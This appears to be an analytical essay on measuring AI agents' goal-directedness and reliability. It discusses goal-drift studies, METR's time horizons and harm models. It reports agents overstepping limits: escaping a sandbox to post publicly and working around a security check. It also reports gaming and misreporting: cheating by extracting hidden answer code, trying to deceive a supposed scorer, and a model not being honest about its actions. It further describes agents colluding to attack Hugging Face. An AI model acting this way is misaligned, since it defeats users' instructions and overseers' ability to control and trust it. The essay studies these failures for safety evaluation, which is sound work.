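An agent may also replace its assigned goal with another. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied this behaviour, which they call goal drift, in a simulated investment fund. They told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and ensured that no share served both goals. They then used news reports and emails from simulated colleagues to pressure the agent to favour the other goal, without directly instructing it to.

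The drift score is how much the share of the budget spent on suitable investments drops under pressure. If an agent puts 80% of its money into them without pressure and 60% with pressure, it scores 0.2. Comparing each agent with its own behaviour without pressure partly controls for differences in ability.

When the prompt simply told the agents to maximise profits, all four models drifted a lot over 30 quarters of trading. The more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, scored above 0.9, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. A more emphatic prompt, which called profit the agent's only goal, significantly reduced drift in every model.

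In a harder test, the agents had the emphatic prompt but first had to pursue profit so that they could reduce emissions later. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched back to reducing emissions, its purchases showed no drift in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters of pursuing profit, though it sometimes failed to sell a few of its old investments. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. A model can therefore be among the worst or the best at keeping its goal, depending on the prompt and the test.

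Arike and colleagues suspect that agents drift partly because they copy the pattern of their earlier actions, much like the models in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task. Most of the drift disappeared when they replaced the profit-seeking period with a meaningless message of the same length. When they instead replaced only the agent's own responses with random text, drift grew with the number of such responses. But most of the correlations between this drift and the original drift weren't statistically significant.

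If the explanation is right, an agent can keep its goal under pressure just by repeating what it did before, as a script would. Steady behaviour over a long run is then weak evidence of goal-directedness. Switching back to an earlier goal is better evidence, because the agent has to change what it has been doing.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so well that Arike and colleagues advised against using their test to compare later models. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that the test had become too easy. With an explicit prompt to maximise profits, newer models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no drift under pressure. The researchers then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Several models continued the drift, and only GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal. Some of the others appeared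 to identify the right goal but struggled to pursue it. An agent that keeps to its goal in its own runs may therefore be unable to return to that goal after another agent's mistakes, and a reliability test that uses only fresh runs would miss this.

### When a reliability gain is only an ability gain

These tests compare an agent's behaviour with different standards, so an improvement in skill affects their scores differently.

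| Measure | Standard of comparison | Effect of better skill, used to the same extent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Completing every task | Rises |
| Everitt and colleagues | The agent's own best performance | Stays the same |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Predictions from a candidate goal | Usually rises |
| Arghal and colleagues' probes | Best moves on the agent's apparent map | May not change |
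| Arike and colleagues | The agent's choices without pressure | May not change |

When random behaviour never succeeds, Everitt and colleagues' formula implies that an agent's success rate is its full-use rate multiplied by its goal-directedness. An agent that could complete 60% of tasks but has a goal-directedness of 0.5 would therefore complete 30%. Its success rate would rise to 45% if either its full-use rate rose to 90% or its goal-directedness rose to 0.75, with the other unchanged. We can't tell which happened from the success rate, or from a time horizon based on it.

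On the behavioural definition, however, some gains in ability do count as gains in goal-directedness. If the travel office's agent learns to operate a new kind of payment page, it can reach its target despite a change that used to stop it, so it converges under more perturbations. Its score on Everitt and colleagues' formula may stay the same. A gain in ability that only makes setbacks rarer doesn't count on either definition.

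Effort can also increase without making an agent more reliable. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) reports that training on longer runs made agents better at tasks that required recovery but worse at some tasks they could already do. On one text-editing task, a model trained on shorter runs succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts, while one trained on longer runs succeeded in 3 of 8 and took nearly twice as many steps. Eight attempts are too few to establish a difference, but failures on another task show how one could arise. The agent often wrote a working program, noticed a small formatting problem and broke the program while trying to fix it.

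Success on a small task also doesn't show that an agent will persist with a larger one. In *Push Your Agent* (2026), agents had to find between 10 and 100 items in a collection of code. Stronger models did better, but without help from the scaffold, even they did much worse on the larger targets, where they submitted duplicates or stopped too soon. Software that tracked their progress reduced both problems, so some of an agent's apparent persistence may again come from its scaffold.

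### The case for measuring the combined result

Someone assessing risk may not need to separate ability from effort. Everitt and colleagues note that AI safety researchers have often treated goal-directedness as a propensity to achieve a goal, which combines the two. This is reasonable because the harm an agent does depends on what it achieves, not on how much of its ability it used. If high towers were dangerous, the able agent that stopped measuring early would be more dangerous despite being less goal-directed. The combined result is also easier to observe, whereas an agent's full ability must always be estimated.

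This argument is convincing if we want to know what an agent will do under the test conditions, but less so if those conditions might change, because a new prompt can change an agent's effort without further training. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2026) found that adding prompts to keep going raised rule-breaking from 29.2% to 58.3% of runs on tasks that agents could not complete within the rules. A combined score from an agent that isn't making a full effort can therefore understate what the same model would do with a different prompt. An assessor who also knows the full-use figure can see how much ability is going unused.

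But an agent may leave an ability unused out of restraint rather than low effort. For example, it might be able to get a ticket by breaking into the airline's server, but not do it. If the evaluator had counted hacking among the relevant abilities, Everitt and colleagues' formula would score the agent as less goal-directed because of this restraint. They make the related point that many ethical principles require goal-directedness to be partial, as when someone tries to make money but not by fraud.

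## Which outcome the agent keeps pursuing

Whether restraint makes an agent less goal-directed depends on which goal we mean. An agent that won't hack the airline may still be doing everything it can to get a ticket legitimately. We can't determine which goal an agent has from reliability metrics, because a benchmark's designer chooses one target in advance and scores the agent only on whether it reached that target.

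A successful run is usually consistent with the agent pursuing any of at least three targets: what the user wanted, the literal instruction, or whatever the grader rewards. We can tell which one the agent was pursuing only when the targets conflict.

### One booking, three possible targets

Suppose a customer of the travel office has to be in Lisbon for a wedding on the 11th and asks for a flight on the 10th. The office scores its agent by whether a reservation appears in the database. The table shows what three agents with different targets would do on an ordinary day and when something goes wrong.

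| Situation | Pursues the customer's aim | Follows the instruction | Pursues the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flight has seats | Books it | Books it | Books it |
| The customer typed "12th" by mistake | Points out the mistake | Books the 12th | Books the 12th |
| The flight is full | Suggests another way to get there | Reports that it can't book the flight | Enters a false reservation |

On a thousand ordinary bookings, all three agents would have the same success rate, pass^k and time horizon. Their responses to the mistyped date show which agent is pursuing the customer's aim, but identifying the one pursuing the score requires the case where the flight is full.

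Benchmark designers try to remove conflicts between the user's aim, the instruction and the score, because an unclear instruction or a faulty grader makes ability harder to measure. The Princeton group left out nearly half of τ-bench's airline tasks for this reason. But if all three always agree, a benchmark can't show which of them an agent is pursuing.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and got three very different results. The model often cheated, which METR defines as improving performance by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

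| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Runs left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row, but we can't say how reliable it is until we choose a target. If the target is to complete the task by permitted means, cheating counts as a failure, and the model becomes unreliable at about 11 hours. The horizon is more than 20 times longer if the target is to get a passing score by any means, because cheating then counts as a way round an obstacle.

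Suppose, for example, that an agent attempts ten 16-hour tasks, completes four properly, cheats on three and fails the other three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if we leave those runs out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. With a steepness b of 1, the corresponding horizons are about 11, 21 and 37 hours.

Excluding the cheating runs can bias the estimate. If an agent cheats mostly on tasks it can't do properly, excluding those runs removes likely failures and makes the agent look more able. Counting them as failures can make it look less able than it is, because it might have been able to complete the tasks properly. For GPT-5.6 Sol, excluding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The upper end of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

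METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The two higher ones are also far beyond the range that its tasks can measure, since only five of the 228 take people 16 hours or more, as the news site The Decoder points out. Based on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend, METR judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result.)

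The time horizon doesn't measure which outcome an agent pursues, and the cheating rate is only limited evidence of it. A high rate shows that the model often reaches a score by means the task forbids, but METR believes that the rate also depends on the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of the tasks. If a clearer sentence about permitted methods stopped most of the cheating, the model would have been pursuing the score only when the instructions didn't clearly rule that out. To find out, METR would have to vary the wording and count how often the model still cheated.

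### When a restriction is the obstacle

When an agent cheats on a test, the damage is mostly limited to the test. But Soares argued that an agent may also treat people who step in as obstacles. Events in 2026 provide some evidence about what persistent agents do when they meet a restriction.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model the company designed to work alone for very long periods. When earlier models reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, they stopped and returned to the user. The new model often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside the sandbox.

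In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The user had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public site. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour getting past the restriction and then posted publicly. Earlier models had also tried to submit their results but gave up.

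This case distinguishes between two instructions, and also between an instruction and a restriction. The model was strikingly goal-directed if the target was a public submission, but it failed if the target was to do what the user had asked. By the second standard, the earlier models did better, but only because they gave up. An observer who saw only that the earlier models had posted nothing in public might have concluded that they respected the user's limit, when they couldn't get past it.

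In some of these failures, the agent may simply have forgotten a limit rather than treated it as an obstacle. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. But forgetting can't explain another case in the post, in which the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check blocked it, the model found a way around and told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to avoid the check.

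OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole run and can halt it. The company restored limited access several weeks before the post and says it has seen no serious circumvention since. It explains that checks on single actions weren't enough because each step can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. Single actions aren't enough to measure an agent's target either, since we can't usually tell from one action which outcome the agent is working towards.

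### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

OpenAI published that post on 20 July, a week after a much larger incident. It had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified weakness in a program to obtain a secret code. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. They attribute around 95% of the agents to an internal research model that they call "highly-persistent", and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol.

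The benchmark created a conflict between the instruction and the score. According to the benchmark's paper, some 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited through the specified weakness, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received one of these impossible tasks. An agent committed to the instruction would have had to report that it couldn't finish, but these agents looked for another way to pass.

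Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret code for any task without using the specified weakness, which would have been enough for a perfect score. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that a scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the code improperly. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, yet the agents spent days trying to deceive it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of their search for information about how the supposed scorer worked.

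The agents' behaviour makes little sense if we look only at the score OpenAI actually used, because they already had what they needed. It makes much more sense if they were trying to pass the test as they understood it. Something similar may be true of Arghal and colleagues' grid agent, since many of its wrong moves were right according to the map it seemed to have. To identify an agent's target, an observer must therefore know what the agent believes as well as what it does.

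Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 expressed interest in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for roughly 60%. An AI system produced these classifications, and the investigators didn't have time to check them carefully.

The agents also pursued outcomes other than passing their own test. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing so that other agents could learn about the scorer, though a few had concluded that they had little chance left anyway. One OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. The agents' behaviour was highly persistent, but it doesn't clearly show that they were pursuing a single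 goal.

The agents understood the limits. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. There were a few exceptions. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to join. Another, which had ignored several limits set by people, asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and apparently complied when a second agent vetoed the idea as manipulative.

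Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI for their investigation and too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse it. They warn that its summaries may be too charitable to the agents. They also didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. The evidence that agents kept going past clear limits is strong because it rests on what they did, but the evidence about their motives is weaker.

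### A model that was less "lazy" but less obedient

In late September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks from start to finish without human help. But it would go ahead without asking the user for permission, sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe, and wasn't always honest about what it had done.

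Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and avoiding "laziness", Jain's word for a tendency to ease off when a task gets difficult. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain as saying that the new model was less lazy than earlier ones but "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorisation.

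A trade-off is plausible because a broken tool and a refused permission can both block a task, and a model that learns to get around one may learn to get around the other. A test that measured only completed tasks would have recorded GPT-6.1 Astra as an improvement. However, this is OpenAI's account of one model, and one case doesn't show that the two properties must move in opposite directions.

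### More capable models broke fewer rules

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton found contrary evidence when they checked whether their τ-bench agents followed four rules: make no unauthorised changes, charge and refund the correct amounts, verify the customer's identity, and resist attempts to get around the airline's policy. The most capable model from each company followed the rules most often, and recent frontier models broke them much less often than older ones. If persistence always made agents less likely to respect limits, we wouldn't expect the models that are best at completing tasks to also be the most compliant.

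But part of the improvement may come from skill. The most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of precise arithmetic. A model that learns to calculate refunds correctly will break this rule less often, even if its tendency to follow rules hasn't changed. The rules against unauthorised changes and policy circumvention are more informative, because they cover cases where the customer may want something the airline forbids. An AI model judged all the violations, and the researchers acknowledge that this makes the results less certain.

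The rate of violations also doesn't show how serious they are. Rabanser and colleagues therefore calculate a safety score from both:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity).

Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. An agent that commits a medium violation in 10% of tasks scores 0.95, and so does one that commits a serious violation in 5%. The second agent is more compliant but no safer on this measure. The researchers keep the score out of their overall reliability figure because an average could hide the catastrophic actions of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time.

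So the Princeton results can be consistent with the summer's incidents. Customer-service tasks are short, and following the rules is part of the job. In the incidents, agents worked for hours or days, sometimes on tasks that had no permitted solution. An agent could break fewer rules than its predecessors in ordinary work and still go further than they did in the rare cases where a rule keeps it from reaching its target.

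Rabanser and colleagues warn against treating reliability as evidence of good goals. They write that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated "while still pursuing goals misaligned with user intent". For example, their outcome-consistency score doesn't penalise an agent that buys the wrong ticket every time.

The evidence on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, is also mixed. In its safety overview, OpenAI reports that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. But the UK government's AI Security Institute found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The two results may come from different situations, in which case each would accurately describe the model's behaviour in one of them.

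### Limits as part of the target

An agent's persistence might overcome a limit, but a limit can also be part of what the agent pursues, as it would be for Byrnes's AI that wants to act with integrity as well as finish its task. As such an agent becomes more goal-directed, it should respect those limits more dependably.

This is a good reply to the claim that goal-directedness must make agents harder to control. OpenAI's experience with memory supports the reply a little, since a model that retained its instructions for longer also followed them for longer, so a gain in reliability made a restriction more effective.

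But the reply only describes a possibility. To find out whether developers have achieved it, evaluators would have to test, as with any other target, whether the agent keeps to the limit under perturbation. For example, they could state the limit in different words, mention it only once at the start of a long run, or make it very hard to respect. An agent that respects a spending limit only when flights are cheap hasn't shown that the limit is part of its target.

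### Stopping, refusing and redirecting

In tests of restrictions, an agent that respects a limit can easily look like one that lacks persistence. The next table compares three agents: one that gives up easily, one that pursues its task regardless of limits, and one that pursues it within them.

| What happens | Gives up easily | Task regardless of limits | Task within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool breaks, but another permitted route exists | Stops | Finds the route | Finds the route |
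| Someone refuses permission, and no permitted route remains | Stops | Uses a forbidden route | Stops and reports |
| The user says stop | Stops | Continues | Stops |
| The user changes the task | Switches, then gives up at an obstacle | Continues the old task | Switches and persists with the new one |

Evaluators need to give the same agent both a fault test and a stop test. With a fault test alone, they can't distinguish the agents in the last two columns. They also can't use a stop test alone to tell an agent that gives up from one that works within limits. OpenAI's earlier models, which stopped at the edge of their sandbox, would have scored well on a test that counted only breaches.

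For refused permission, an evaluator could use matched tasks that contain a useful shortcut. In one version the agent may take the shortcut, and in the other someone has told it not to. Let P be the share of runs in which the agent takes the shortcut when it is permitted, and F the share when it is forbidden. A simple measure of restraint is

1 − F/P.

An agent that takes the shortcut in 80% of runs when it is allowed and 8% when it is forbidden scores 0.9. An agent that ignores the refusal takes the shortcut equally often in both cases, so F equals P and it scores 0. If an agent never finds the shortcut even when allowed, P is 0 and the score is undefined, as it should be, because an agent shouldn't get credit for refraining from something it can't do. The runs where the shortcut is allowed provide a baseline for measuring restraint, just as a replay without re-planning provides one for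 measuring recovery.

To test stopping, the evaluator could interrupt runs at different points, including just before the agent finishes, when stopping would waste the most work. The evaluator would then measure how much the agent does towards the old target after the instruction arrives, including through processes it has left running or other agents it has asked for help. The agent must also know that someone has told it to stop. When Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, several waited, but some of them thought the service was faulty, so we can't conclude that they were respecting a decision.

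Giving the agent a new instruction tests whether people can redirect its persistence. Suppose the customer changes the destination from Lisbon to Porto when the agent is halfway through a difficult booking. An agent that drops Lisbon and works just as hard to book Porto fits Christiano's picture of a system that anyone can redirect with a new prompt. An agent that completes the Lisbon booking first sticks more firmly to its original goal, which may help when the new message comes from a fraudster but not when it comes from the customer. Studies of goal drift have similarly changed an agent's goal during a run, but they have not tried to stop the agent.

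These tests would be less informative if agents behaved differently when they suspected they were being tested. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about its evaluation environment, and the AI publication Transformer describes GPT-6 Astra as remarkably aware of being evaluated. Evaluators could reduce this problem by basing tests on real incidents, as OpenAI did, and by recording how agents respond to stops and refusals in everyday use.

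METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It would be more worried by a future model that seemed to misbehave much less, since that model might only have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that tests before release can't settle whether such a model behaves better or just hides its misbehaviour, and that outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out.

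## What rising reliability says about risk

Developers have commercial reasons to make agents more reliable, whatever the effect on risk. In December 2025, Anthropic invited Claude users to tell an AI interviewer their hopes and fears about AI, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that unreliability was the most common concern. About 27% of participants raised it, compared with 22% for jobs and the economy, 22% for the loss of human autonomy, and 7% for existential risk. Rabanser and colleagues cite the survey as evidence that many people share their concern about unreliable AI.

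### What customers are asking for

The ranking depends on who answers and how the question is asked. These respondents already used Claude, many named unreliability as one of several concerns, and an AI model sorted their answers. When Anthropic instead gave Americans a list of 20 possible harms, job loss came first, with 64% worried about it.

Besides agents that fail to finish their work, the survey's category includes invented facts, fake citations and the effort of checking answers. A developer can reduce all of these without making a model better at getting around obstacles. For example, in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages because its chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. A chatbot that could only quote the airline's policy page would be no more goal-directed than a script, but it would have avoided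 this mistake.

Demand for persistence comes mainly from automation, because when nobody reviews an agent's work before it takes effect, the agent has to deal with problems like a broken web page itself. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. OpenAI, a leading developer, seems to treat a lack of persistence as a defect to fix, since it is working on models for very long solo runs and wants to avoid "laziness" in them.

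This shows what developers are trying to build, but not which targets their agents will pursue or whether the agents will stop when told. Customers also want different things. Concern about autonomy, which includes AI making decisions without oversight, was nearly as common as concern about unreliability, while 12% of people worried that AI was too restricted. A developer could respond to this demand with agents that persist either within limits or regardless of them.

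### Two trends that seem to disagree

METR's time horizons have grown very quickly, although the estimated speed depends on the period and the set of tasks.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 paper | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| METR, January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| METR, January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Later readings, including Anthropic's | About 4 months | 8 times |

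Some of the apparent acceleration comes from changes in measurement. When METR enlarged its task suite in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These revisions shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. In March, after publishing the 89-day figure, METR also corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. Growth has clearly been fast, but its exact rate is uncertain, and so are extrapolations from it.

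Rabanser and colleagues, by contrast, found only small improvements in overall reliability over 24 months of model releases. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors, even though new models were noticeably more accurate.

Both results can be right because greater ability lengthens an agent's time horizon but doesn't necessarily raise its consistency score. Suppose an older agent always succeeds on 20 out of 100 tasks, succeeds half the time on another 20 and always fails on the other 60. A newer agent always succeeds on 60, succeeds half the time on 20 and always fails on 20. Average success rises from 30% to 70%, which would lengthen the horizon a lot if the newly solved tasks were the longer ones. But outcome consistency is 0.80 for both agents, because each is unpredictable on 20 tasks.

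The scales also differ, because a horizon can keep doubling while a reliability score can't exceed 1. On METR's curve with a steepness b of 1, an agent with a five-hour horizon succeeds on 83% of one-hour tasks. Doubling the horizon to ten hours raises the success rate to 91%, and doubling it again to twenty hours raises the rate only to 95%. Steady exponential growth in the horizon therefore looks like slowing progress on a scale from 0 to 1.

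In *New Paper*, a blog post on an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that reliability could be improving more slowly than accuracy without improving slowly in absolute terms. A straight-line projection would have agents reach perfect reliability in about three years. They reject that projection because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. METR's trend is compatible with this expectation. If horizons doubled every four months and b stayed at 1, success on one-hour tasks would take a little over a year to go from 90% to 99%, and about as long again to reach 99.9%. Little data supports METR's curve at such high success rates, so this calculation shows only that the two views are consistent, not when agents will reach either level.

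The Princeton index also includes something that has little to do with persistence. It is the average of three scores: consistency, robustness and predictability. To measure predictability, the researchers ask an agent after each task how confident it is that it succeeded. If c is its stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then

predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)².

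An agent that reports 90% confidence and then fails a task scores 0.19 on it. The same failure would have scored 0.99 if the agent had reported 10% confidence.

On Princeton's tracker, most of the difference between the agents with the highest and lowest overall reliability comes from predictability.

| Score | Lowest-ranked agent | Highest-ranked agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
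| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.18 |

The index could therefore rise a good deal because agents got better at judging their own work, even if they responded to obstacles exactly as before. A flat index also doesn't show that persistence is unchanged, because fault robustness is already close to its maximum and trajectory consistency can fall when an agent finds new routes.

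Whether reliability is rising depends on the metric. Time horizons have risen a lot, and Rabanser and colleagues found noticeable gains in compliance with rules and in calibration, which is how well stated confidence matches the actual success rate. Outcome consistency has improved little.

Even METR's horizons can appear to grow at different rates depending on the success rate used. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file, shows the 50% horizon doubling between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 while the 80% horizon rose only from about 66 to 70 minutes. The uncertainty is large, so this difference may be noise. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, as its 50% and 80% horizons have over the long run.

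### How far a longer horizon should change our minds

A longer time horizon is some evidence that a new model is more persistent than its predecessor, meaning that it more often finds another way to its target after a setback. But the new model probably knows more, so we would often expect a longer horizon even if it were no more persistent.

Bayes' rule tells us how much the evidence should matter. All the numbers here are invented. Say we start with a 30% probability that persistence has risen. If it has, the chance of seeing a longer horizon is 90%, and if it hasn't, the chance is 60%. After seeing a longer horizon, the probability that persistence has risen is

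(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 39%.

Now suppose that, instead of measuring the horizon, an evaluator gives both models the same recorded faults, each of which would spoil a fixed plan, and the new model reroutes around them more often. We might put the chance of this result at 80% if persistence has risen and 20% if it hasn't. The 20% allows for the possibility that the new model simply knows the alternative tools better. Starting again from 30%, the probability is now

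(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%.

The fault test is more informative because increased knowledge is less likely to produce the same result. The size of the gap depends on the numbers, but growth in the horizon is weak evidence whenever we would have expected it anyway. With these numbers, a horizon that failed to grow would be more informative, since it would lower the probability from 30% to about 10%.

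Repeating the calculation for every new model would also be a mistake, because successive increases in time horizon may have the same cause. If growing knowledge explains the first increase, it probably explains the next two as well, so they add much less evidence. Counting all three as independent would raise the probability to 59%, which is too high. For the same reason, we can still be unsure what is driving an exponential trend after twenty data points.

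This calculation helps to answer the objection that calling a capability trend "goal-directedness" adds no evidence. The objection is correct about anyone who has already taken the trend into account. Someone who moved from 30% to 39% because of METR's results should stay at 39% when those results are given a new name. Similarly, a risk assessment would count the same data twice if it listed longer horizons as evidence of greater capability and then listed "increased goal-directedness" as a further reason for concern.

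The new name can still expose an inconsistency. Someone might accept that agents now recover from errors over many hours of work, but also believe that AI systems don't pursue anything and find that reassuring. On the behavioural definition, those beliefs conflict, at least for the targets in those tasks. Noticing the conflict could reasonably change the person's mind without new data. But it wouldn't tell them whether the agent would resist a person who tried to stop it, which matters most for risk.

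### Fewer accidents, but more success with the wrong target

If an agent has the right target, greater reliability usually makes it safer. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that bought something without asking the user to confirm. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which the group sent to a US government standards centre, argues that agents can pose a threat without being misaligned. An airline agent that approves a refund in three out of five identical cases is a problem even if its operator wouldn't object to any of its aims.

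Reliability makes an agent with the wrong target more likely to achieve it. This is why Hägele and colleagues would prefer a misaligned AI to be inconsistent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face might have done less damage if they had given up sooner.

A simple model combines these effects. Let p be the chance that an agent reaches whatever target it has, and w the share of runs in which the target is wrong. Let a be the average harm when it fails, and m the average harm when it reaches a wrong target. Then the expected harm per run is

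(1 − p)a + wpm.

Raising p reduces the first term and increases the second. Overall, harm falls if w is less than a/m and rises if w is greater. Suppose a failure does 1 unit of harm on average and reaching a wrong target does 1,000 (both invented figures). An improvement in reliability from 80% to 95% then has the following effects:

| Runs with a wrong target | Expected harm at 80% | Expected harm at 95% |
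|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 in 100 | 8.20 | 9.55 |

People can agree that agents have become more reliable and still disagree about whether this makes them safer, because they disagree about how often agents have wrong targets and how much harm would follow. Neither time horizons nor consistency scores help settle that disagreement.

The model holds w constant as reliability improves, but w may change. An agent that remembers its instructions for longer may adopt a wrong target less often, as OpenAI's experience with memory suggests. But training that rewards only completed tasks may teach an agent to pursue the score or ignore limits. Evaluators would have to measure w directly, by testing agents in situations where the user's aim, the instruction and the score conflict.

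As agents become more reliable, companies are also likely to give them more work and check less of it. Checks that catch ordinary mistakes might also catch a wrong target, so removing them increases the harm that a wrong target can do. Anthropic's April risk update on Claude Mythos Preview describes a threat of this sort, in which powerful organisations use AI models heavily, for example to write large amounts of critical code, and the models take advantage of their position. Organisations are unlikely to use a model this heavily unless it is fairly reliable.

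### How risk assessments use the horizon

In their 2026 assessments, METR and Anthropic treat performance on long tasks as evidence of what a model can do (its capability). They assess what it tends to do (its propensities) mostly from its behaviour.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol focused more on capabilities than alignment because METR considers capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models, though it expects alignment to matter more as capabilities improve. It concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, and it discussed cheating and concealing misbehaviour separately, as undesirable propensities. A run in which the model cheated could therefore affect the capability assessment, by changing the measured time horizon, and also serve as an example of misconduct in the discussion of propensities.

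METR also used its time horizons as supporting evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) judged this evidence inadequate, partly because the survey's lowest option for the probability that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months was "<50%". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own evaluations. It writes that its time horizons inform its "impressions of capabilities", and it does not use them to draw conclusions about the model's goals.

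One claim in Anthropic's earlier report on sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 is that the model has limited capability in long-horizon software tasks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) addresses "dangerous coherent misaligned goals" separately, in its alignment assessment. Limited ability on long tasks can therefore be part of the case that a model is safe, even though customers would see it as a defect. As developers improve that ability, this part of the safety case weakens even if the model's propensities stay the same.

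Anthropic draws on observed conduct to judge propensity. In the April update, it reported a "willingness to perform misaligned actions in service of completing difficult tasks", though it didn't think this significantly raised the risk of serious harm. It rated the overall risk as very low but higher than for previous models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

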